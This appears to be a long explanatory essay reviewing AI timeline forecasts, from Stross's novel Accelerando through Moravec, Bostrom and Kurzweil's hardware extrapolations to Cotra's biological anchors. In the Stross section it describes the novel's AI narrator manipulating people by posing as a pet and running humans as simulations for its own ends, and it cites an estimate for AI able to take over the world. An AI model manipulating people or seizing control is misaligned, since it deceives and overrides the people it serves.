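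Firms can already automate much of this, and the main obstacle to the rest may be the law. British companies, for example, must have at least one human director. When the user eamag (2026) posted *Accelerando (2005)* to the forum Hacker News in May 2026, readers argued about how far such limits would hold. One thought the world was heading towards AI-run companies suing each other in AI courts that give verdicts in milliseconds. Others replied that judges would never hand over their authority. Still others pointed out that arbitration agreements already keep many disputes out of court, and one of them linked to an AI arbitrator offered by the American Arbitration Association.

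The same readers discussed a common objection to predictions of mass unemployment, that companies can't sell anything if nobody earns a wage. In the novel, companies can be each other's customers. This answers the objection logically, because a buyer doesn't have to be human. But if people own the companies, they still receive the profits after their wages stop. People lose both only when companies own themselves, like the ones in Manfred's web. The novel's scenario therefore depends on a change in who owns property as well as in what machines can do.

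Later in the book, a system called Economics 2.0 replaces ordinary markets. Minds far beyond the human level trade in it, and it runs too fast and changes too often for unmodified people to take part. Some people upgrade their minds to join. One Hacker News reader remembered the effects of the upgrade as similar to descriptions of sociopathy.

The literary scholar Marszalski (2021) points out that economic theories from mercantilism to neoliberalism all deal with scarcity and the needs of biological humans. He reads Stross as asking who could take part in an economy once that is no longer true.

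Economists would normally expect a less productive person to find something to trade, even with a far more productive partner. This could fail if dealing with the person costs more than their work is worth. Stross quotes a 1993 essay in which Moravec describes this problem. Moravec compares a human mind in a world of fast software to a deep-sea diver plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. Somebody would have to translate every exchange into a form that the human could understand, which would raise "the cost of doing business". The argument depends on how much translation costs, and it might become very cheap, since machines would be doing it.

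In the novel it doesn't save many people. By the fifth decade, eight out of ten living humans have joined the new civilisation. Later in the same chapter, about two billion mostly unmodified people are left in its wreckage. In the last chapter, *Survivor*, humans live in habitats between the stars because the solar system is closed to them.

Stross gives no wages, prices or employment figures for any of this, so the plot is not evidence that it will happen. But it does describe a way people could become economically obsolete without machines taking each job in turn.

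### The three arguments of 2011

Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011) because readers of *Accelerando* kept assuming he believed in the singularity. His short answer is "Santa Claus doesn't exist." The longer answer covers superintelligent AI, *mind uploading* (copying a person's mind into a computer) and the idea that people already live in a simulation. He says he cannot prove any of them impossible and is only judging how likely they are.

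Stross's argument about AI matters most for dates. He assumes that people would reach superintelligence through human-equivalent AI, which he thinks is unlikely because nobody has much reason to build it. Human intelligence comes from human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A company that pays for a machine wants it to do useful work, not sleep for a third of the day, get bored or have plans of its own. He says he doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about where to go.

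He adds an ethical obstacle. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder, and evolving thousands of such programs and discarding the failures might be genocide. Societies might therefore restrict this research as they restrict research on human embryos.

Stross also describes a kind of AI that people might want instead, an idea he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder. Some people with brain damage locate their sense of self in an outside object, and an AI might locate its own in the person it serves, so that it treats that person's needs as its own. He thinks such an AI would almost certainly not make itself superintelligent.

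Readers objected in the comments that Stross had considered only AI modelled on a human being, and this seems to be the main weakness of his argument. Human-level AI doesn't have to be lazy, conscious or moody. Companies have strong reasons to want human-level ability without those drawbacks, and OpenAI's definition of AGI requires only the ability. Even if nobody wants an artificial person, Stross could be wrong about when machines will outthink people.

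Stross's argument would still hold if a machine could not have the ability without being conscious. One commenter suggested that understanding language, taking hints, driving a car and playing chess might turn out to require consciousness. Another replied that machines had already done half the list with "no consciousness required". Machines can now do all four to a useful standard, and there is no accepted evidence that any of them is conscious, so the case that the ability requires consciousness is weaker than it was in 2011.

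A reader called Simon raised a different objection: he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with its own goals tomorrow if they could. Stross's argument is about what most customers want, but a single capable group could build such a machine even if most customers didn't want it.

The comparison with the right hand is also doubtful. An AI that treats its owner's needs as its own may have a good reason to become more intelligent, and nothing in Schroeder's design rules this out. If the owner has cancer, for example, the assistant would be more useful as a brilliant medical researcher.

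The second argument mostly concerns what would happen if uploading worked. Stross thinks it may well be possible, but expects a religious war over it, because a working upload would suggest that there is no immortal soul. He also suspects that simulating a body and its surroundings would be harder than simulating the mind. Several readers doubted that there would be a war. One, a believer, wrote that Christianity has long had room for intelligent beings without souls, such as the dwarfs of mythology.

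Uploading matters to the plot of *Accelerando*, where researchers upload lobsters in chapter 1 and people are uploaded later, but most forecasts of AI don't involve copying anyone's brain. Progress on uploading has been slow. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and running a mind on a computer would take more than a wiring diagram.

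Stross's third argument is that nobody inside a simulation could show that they were in one, and that the idea would make a good basis for a religion. This argument has no bearing on the date.

In the comments, a reader who assumed that Moore's Law would continue was told that chipmakers were already close to its limits, because the features on their chips were only about 20 nanometres across. Progress did become harder and more expensive, but it didn't stop. The largest graphics processors had about 3 billion transistors in 2011 and 208 billion in 2024, partly because the later ones joined two pieces of silicon in one package. That is a doubling roughly every two years, which is still more than three times as long as the 7.6 months in the novel.

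Stross himself predicted that machines would get better and better at anticipating what people need, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He did not expect an "AI-mediated exponential outburst", fast or slow. His prediction describes the assistants that people use in 2026 quite well. It describes the aims of their developers less well, since several developers openly want AI that can do AI research.

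Stross came closest to giving a date when he said it would be unwise to live on the assumption that any of this would arrive in his lifetime. He was born in 1964 and would turn ninety in 2054. Toby Ord's median estimate for AI that could take over the world is 2038, 16 years before that.

### What Stross has said since

In a follow-up a week after the essay, Stross traced belief in the singularity back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the follow-up, readers wondered whether this was more than guilt by association, and one asked whether geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was.

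Stross returned to the theme in a LessWrong discussion of *Accelerando*, apparently in the autumn of 2025, where he called the whole set of beliefs "a re-implementation of Christianity". The history of a belief can't show that it is false, and it gives no reason to distrust a measurement of how fast chips are improving. But it might be a reason to trust believers' intuitions less, if they want the singularity for the same reasons that other people want heaven.

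In the same discussion he wrote that current AI was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box" but a hype bubble, and that he was "pretty certain it's going to burst in the next few months". A reader asked him for a testable version, such as 80% confidence that Nvidia's share price would fall to 80% of its current level within six months. Without such terms, what counts as bursting is somewhat debatable. But by October 2026, AI companies were still raising and spending more money than they had a year earlier, so on any ordinary reading the prediction was wrong.

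The state of the market can't settle Stross's separate claim about intelligence. The LessWrong post agreed with him that there was a bubble and something shallow about how current AI solves problems. It still predicted that further training would overcome this shallowness, and pointed out that the internet came to dominate commerce after the dot-com crash. Stross's claim is difficult to check because he didn't name anything that an AI would have to do before he would call it intelligent.

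He also objected to the post calling the novel's future "reasonably nice". The narrator is Aineko, a superintelligent AI that looks like a robot cat because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. By chapter 8 most of humanity is dead. The human characters in the final chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes.

He repeated this in May 2026 on Hacker News, where he posts as cstross. He wrote that people should never believe *Accelerando* is in favour of AI, because "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct". One reader disagreed, arguing that if simulated people live on without disease or shortages, the story is optimistic whatever Stross intended, and gives the rich an excuse to ignore present problems. Their dispute is over whether a perfect simulation of a person counts as survival, which better forecasting wouldn't resolve.

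Stross was replying to a reader who admired a scene from the first chapter. In it, an AI phones Manfred and explains how it learned English, by creating a "billion-node neural network" and feeding it *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street* at top speed. The reader was amazed that anyone had written this in 2005. Stross answered that he had written it in 1998, and that "the direction things were going in was obvious in the late 90s". (He gave 2002 as the year the story was first published, but the book's own publication history has June 2001.)

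The scene is a good guess about method, since developers later taught machines language by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing. His remark is also compatible with his scepticism, because someone can foresee the direction of a technology without believing that it will surpass human intelligence, or knowing how long that would take.

The novel's timeline was too early even for ordinary gadgets. According to the LessWrong post, most of the technology in chapter 1, which seems to be set in the 2010s, could only just be built when the post was written and might take another one to eight years to become real products. That would make the chapter at least ten years too early, even though it is the one set closest to the time when Stross was writing.

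## Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil: dates from the growth of computing power

In Stross's novel, the singularity comes when the solar system has enough computing power per gram. Several forecasters have instead used the human brain as the threshold, extending the trend in computing power per dollar until an affordable machine matches a brain's operations per second.

### From the retina to the brain

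Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, derived his figure of 10^8 MIPS per brain from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Nobody could count a brain's operations directly, but programmers had written robot-vision software that did roughly the retina's job, so they knew how much computing the job took. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

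1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. About ten times a second, each one signals whether its small patch of the image contains an edge or a movement. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

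The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". In the mid-1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the switch raised his answer tenfold.

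Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and if his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would sound about as plausible.

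Moravec's date also depended on the price of the computer. The best experimental supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected their successors to pass 10^8 MIPS within a decade, but he didn't think anybody would use them to imitate a person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore based his date on a machine that cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. From that trend, he expected home computers to reach 10^8 MIPS before 2030.

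Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his expectations had changed:

| When | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

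Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold, which accounts for less than seven years of delay if computers double in capacity every year. His predicted date moved more than forty years later, mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine. He was too pessimistic about this, as AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers to train a single model because they can sell copies of it to millions of people.

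### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal intelligence, at about one stage per decade. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, set out this schedule:

| Period | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles objects, using fixed programs |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learns from success, failure, "good!" and "bad!" |
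| 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS | Primate | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of the world |
| 2030–2040 | 30 million MIPS | Human | Reasons, and works out how to achieve a stated goal |

Moravec thought that machines would surpass people mentally and physically "in about fifty years", or around 2044. In his Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people with minds like those of lizards. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

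In the same schedule, he predicted that robots would displace workers in the primary industries first, and that for a while people might earn a living by amusing one another. He expected that by around 2050 voters would have gradually lowered the retirement age towards birth, and most people would live on a pension. Governments would pay for the pensions by taxing robot companies.

Moravec's first generation of robots did not arrive on time. Computers with the processing power he specified were cheap well before 2010, but the robots in people's homes that year were mostly small vacuum cleaners. In 2026, robots that can do general housework are still in trials or early products. AI gained language and reasoning, which he put in the last generation, before robots could handle objects reliably.

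Moravec had partly foreseen this too. He pointed out that people find arithmetic and chess hard because evolution had little time to improve those skills, while seeing and moving feel easy after hundreds of millions of years of selection. He compared computing power to water rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and chess in the foothills, while locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. His ranking of abilities has held up better than his dates, at least for manual dexterity.

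### Vinge and Bostrom

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting it would arrive within thirty years. Vinge would have counted an intelligent computer, a computer network that "wakes up", or people who work so closely with computers that the combination is superhuman.

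Vinge justified the range by the steady improvement of hardware and gave no calculation of his own. He described a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, and that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, the difference between those two estimates is about 35 years of progress. Vinge thought that if the second was right, hardware progress might level off before computers matched the brain, and there might never be a singularity.

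In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) calculated when supercomputers would match the human brain, using two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower estimate was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. For the upper estimate, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024.

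AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for machines of that size, which makes the latest date 2034. Bostrom claimed that there was a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, which ends close to that date. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that one could also make a case against. Overall, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

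### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 calculations per second, and a faster trend. He explains the trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Both then grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil fitted such a curve to twentieth-century machines and found that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. In a timeline published by Computerwoche, the first date is 2020.

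Kurzweil's most famous dates are 2029 and 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes him as expecting AI to pass a valid Turing test in 2029, and so to reach human levels of intelligence. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also said that AI will by then do everything any human can do. That is much harder than passing the test, since it includes physical work. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on the Turing test prediction. Its rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, while Turing's own prediction concerned five minutes of questioning.

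AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add 10^26 calculations per second, which equals his figure for all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's production to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, which he calls the singularity.

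AI Impacts can't see why Kurzweil puts the change at the point when machine intelligence is a billion times humanity's, and not in the early 2030s, when it first matches humanity's. This gap is serious because nothing else in his argument points to 2045 specifically. His curve doesn't quite fit the date either, since it reaches 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 only in 2049. PC Gamer reports that he has stood by both of his predicted dates in interviews about his follow-up book.

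### If the brain estimate is wrong

If the brain needs ten times more computing than a forecaster assumed, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings, and if it needs a thousand times more, by ten:

| Doubling time | Brain needs 10 times more | 1,000 times more | 10,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 20 years | 27 years |

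Kurzweil emphasised that even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power would change his dates little, which is true if his curve is right. If matching the brain takes 10^19 operations per second, his figure for simulating every connection in detail, a $1,000 computer would reach that level in about 2031 instead of 2023. But the argument depends on rapid doubling, because an error of the same size shifts the date by more years when progress is slower.

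Carlsmith (2020) produced the most thorough review of the estimates, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, for the funder Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first adds up the computation needed to model the signals between neurons. The second, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain whose function people can reproduce on a computer. The third uses the physical limits on how much computation the brain's energy supply allows, and the fourth uses the amount of communication inside the brain. Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software.

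The entry *Joe Carlsmith* in a wiki about the blog *Astral Codex Ten* gives his probable range as 10^13 to 10^17. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall inside it, but the range spans a factor of 10,000, or 27 years if computing per dollar doubles every two years. The review therefore supports Moravec's threshold only as a plausible rough estimate.

### When the hardware arrived

The fastest supercomputers have passed all of these estimates except the detailed simulation:

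| Operations per second | Whose estimate | Year a supercomputer reached it | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec | 2005 | A car drove itself around a desert course |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith | 2008 | A program beat professionals at a simple form of two-player poker |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 2011 | IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* |
| 10^17 | Bostrom's upper figure | 2018 | Programs beat the best Go players, and language models wrote short passages |

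Bostrom's earliest and latest hardware dates were both right, but none of the machines that met them brought human-level AI. In his 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

Machines like these cost around $100 million or more, and AI researchers rarely had the use of them. Moravec's forecast was about a much cheaper computer, and it did well. In 2016 Nvidia sold a $129,000 machine for AI research that ran at about 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second. By 2025 one of its graphics cards, with a list price of $999, exceeded 10^14 at the reduced precision common in AI. This beats his deadline of 2030, though only if specialised arithmetic counts. The main processor in the same home computer manages well under a million MIPS. (Moravec had used the same generous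 rule for Deep Blue, whose general-purpose power was only about a thousand MIPS.)

A card like that can run a model that converses fluently and writes working programs, so cheap hardware did arrive at roughly the same time as machines that seem intelligent. But the card could not have trained the model. Moravec anticipated this too when he suggested in 1998 that large factory computers would do the learning and cheap robots would run copies of the result.

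Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. His curve predicted that $1,000 would buy about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2025, some 500 times what the graphics card delivered. He expected computing per dollar to double at an accelerating rate, but doublings have taken longer since 2005. If they now take two years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second in the late 2030s, instead of in 2023 as he predicted. This removes much of his original reason for expecting human-level AI by 2029, though it doesn't rule out that date, since companies can buy far more than $1,000 of computing.

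### Hardware without software

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough. He joked that the field lacked the theoretical work of two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, the growth of computing power can't be used to predict a date, because the date depends on theoretical breakthroughs whose timing nobody can extrapolate.

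The forecasters knew that intelligent machines would need software as well as powerful hardware. Vinge expected writing the software to involve many false starts, so that intelligent machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil granted that software was the more controversial part. He expected it to come from studying the brain, and argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts replies that he never compared this progress with the amount of understanding required, so even fast progress could come too late for his forecast. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that each advance in understanding the brain makes the next one harder. Bostrom also looked to neuroscience, and called his estimate of fifteen years "a wild guess".

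Each forecast combines a measurable trend in computing power with a guess about when the software will be ready. The precision of the trend can make the forecast seem more reliable than it is.

Moravec argued that AI software had failed because it lacked powerful enough hardware. He wrote that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. As funding fell, researchers moved from machines that cost millions of dollars to ones that cost thousands, and improvements in technology only offset the move to cheaper machines. After 1990, the computing power available to AI researchers doubled every year. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-written rules at 10 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition and self-driving vehicles improved in the same period.

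Later events mostly support him. In 1997 Bostrom doubted *backpropagation*, a method of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, because it did well with a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used it on two graphics cards to train a network with about 650,000 neurons, which won a major image-recognition contest. Developers still train large language models this way, with many improvements, some of them important, but the core method is decades old and needed faster computers to work at this scale.

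This makes it reasonable to expect better software when computing gets cheaper, and McCarthy's view looks much less plausible than it did in the 1970s. But it doesn't establish how much computing is enough. The retina calculation estimates the computing needed to run a finished mind, while learning methods use most of their computing on training. Cotra's later forecast therefore starts from the computing needed for training.

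If the software comes late, the change could also be more abrupt. The Foresight Institute suggested that somebody might discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the processing power to run a human mind was already cheap and plentiful. By 2024, companies had built clusters of 100,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster performs about 10^20 operations per second, enough to run a million human-level minds at once by Moravec's estimate, or a thousand by Bostrom's upper estimate.

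## Cotra's biological anchors, 2020: dates from the cost of training

Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), based its dates on the amount of computation needed to train a mind. This is much larger than the computing power needed to run one, which Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil used for their dates.

TAI, or *transformative AI*, is AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra has in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, fast enough to double the economy in under three years instead of 23. Because TAI is defined by its effect rather than its abilities, it could still be worse than people at some jobs. Cotra's dates are for the year when somebody could afford to train such a model, but building it could take longer.

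### How much computation training takes

Cotra calculates the cost of training a neural network as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per *subjective second*, the work that corresponds to one second of a person's thinking.
- H is the *effective horizon*, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of experience, or data points, it has to learn from.

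Cotra sets F at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she judges the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. A typical network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With α at about 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs 74% more data. A reader of her later update puts the resulting median at 22 trillion data points. If each requires 32 subjective seconds, training takes 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

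Cotra was least sure of H, the effective horizon. A model that answers customer-service calls can learn from feedback after seconds or minutes, but one that has to learn to master a new skill over several months might need months of experience for every data point. Training usually mixes short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her examples, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and if it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years.

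She therefore split the neural-network estimate into three and added estimates based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. Each of these *anchors* has a weight, her probability that it is roughly right:

| Anchor | Median training cost with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
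| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach about 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. She still found the resulting 10^27 FLOP implausibly low. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If a thousand or ten thousand times as much computation were enough, she reasoned, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore ruled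 out any amount below AlphaStar's and partly discounted amounts up to 10^27 FLOP, which moved the median to 10^28.

The genome anchor starts from the 750 megabytes of information in human DNA. Evolution produced large brains from short genomes, and engineers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted this because of mice, whose genomes are about as long as ours. If the shortcut were available, researchers could have spent roughly $2 million to train a mouse-sized model that picks up new video games within about an hour of play, but nobody had such a model.

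For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any one time over 10^16 seconds, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. The total is 10^41 FLOP, which excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Readers debated this omission in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, where one replied that it hardly mattered because nobody would get anywhere near this anchor.

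The economist David Roodman reviewed an early draft, and his main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. A weighted mixture of rival theories can look odd, since at most one of them is right. The mixture made little difference to the median, however. The anchors that require less training compute have a combined weight of 35% and the possibilities that require more have another 35%, so the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor.

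### When somebody could afford it

Training becomes affordable in the first year Y for which

S(Y) × C(Y) × A(Y) ≥ R

where R is the training cost with 2020 algorithms, S is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run, C is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A is the efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020.

Cotra started C at 10^17 FLOP per dollar and doubled it every two and a half years. For A, she assumed that *algorithmic progress* would halve the computation needed for a fixed level of performance every two to three years. She expected S to rise quickly and then level off at 1% of GDP. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she also assumed that algorithmic gains would stop after about 45 years and hardware gains after about 50.

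The blogger Scott Alexander compared these trends with later data in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He says Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 1.3, so computation itself would grow about 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's figures are 3.6-fold for computation and 3.0-fold for algorithms, or 10.7-fold together. Epoch's estimate of hardware improvement, 1.35-fold a year according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, is almost the same as Cotra's, so the difference in computation comes mostly from more spending and longer training runs.

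A simplified version of Cotra's model, applied to the medium-horizon anchor, shows how much these differences matter. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so effective computation has to grow by a factor of 10^11 to reach this anchor. The ceiling in the last column is 1% of American GDP, about $210 billion in 2020 and growing by 3% a year.

| Trends used | Computation, per year | Algorithms, per year | Date with unlimited spending | Date with the ceiling |
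|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's of 2020 | 2.8× | 1.3× | 2040 | 2045 |
| Epoch's for computation only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 2036 | 2045 |
| Epoch's for algorithms only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 2032 | 2032 |
| Epoch's for both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 2031 | 2031 |

Replacing both trends brings the date forward by 14 years, almost entirely because of faster algorithmic progress. If spending grows faster but algorithms improve at Cotra's rate, developers reach the spending ceiling sooner and then wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms, which arrive no earlier than before.

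The unlimited column is unrealistic for the slower trends. On Cotra's values, the training run of 2040 would cost about $7 trillion. Spending cannot grow indefinitely at the 2.1-fold a year her figures imply, because a $1 billion training run would become a $32 trillion one after 14 years, roughly the annual output of the American economy. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that growth in training computation will start to slow in about four years, around 2029. That would be before the 2031 run in the table, which costs something like $130 billion. An early slowdown in spending would push the 2031 date back, and more so if researchers need ever larger experiments to keep improving their algorithms.

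Forecasters also disagree about how much compute training would require. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, a later forecast, puts the median requirement at 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. At Epoch's rate of algorithmic progress, this equals about 3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a tenth of Cotra's medium-horizon figure. The tenfold difference shifts the forecast date by about one year on Epoch's trends, but by four years on Cotra's once spending has reached its ceiling.

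### From 2050 to 2040, and later

Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and a probability of about 15% by 2036. The median is later than the 2045 in the table because she gave weight to anchors that require more computation, and because she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if training it took more computation than evolution used.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. She put the probability of its arrival at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. From the change in the 2036 figure, she calculated that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

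Her biggest reason was that she had come to think a less capable model would be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that automated most of AI research would be enough, because it could speed up the development of systems that automate everything else. Programming also gives quick feedback and has plenty of examples to learn from, so the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently. This made short-horizon training look more plausible.

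She also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. In the capped calculation above, this correction alone would move the date from 2045 to 2041.

In a forecasting tournament, *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into Cotra's model, kept her anchors, and got a date of around 2090, later than her own. With Epoch's trends, the same model and anchors can give a date close to 2030.

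Cotra has not published a full new version of the model. In 2023 she estimated that AI was 13 years from automating 99% of remote jobs, which implied 2036. In a later comment she gave a milestone weaker than transformative AI about a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. Her more recent writing on Planned Obsolescence is about automating AI research, where she expects AI to reach what she calls supremacy within about five years. These dates are for different events, so the gap between 2050 and the early 2030s overstates how far she has moved on any one of them.

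### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that engineers don't have to follow evolution's route to intelligence, so the amount of computation that brains or evolution used is a poor guide to how much a machine needs. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the date of the first aeroplane by measuring how much energy birds use. He expected AI to come from a new method that a smooth trend in algorithmic progress would not capture.

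Moravec's early dates are a precedent for Cotra's. She tried to show that her method was steadier, and that applying it in earlier years would also have given a date around 2050. Yudkowsky was unimpressed. He predicts, in a paraphrase by Alexander that the wiki entry *Bio Anchors* reproduces, that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. A method can be consistent and still inaccurate, because a wrong threshold can give the same wrong date every time.

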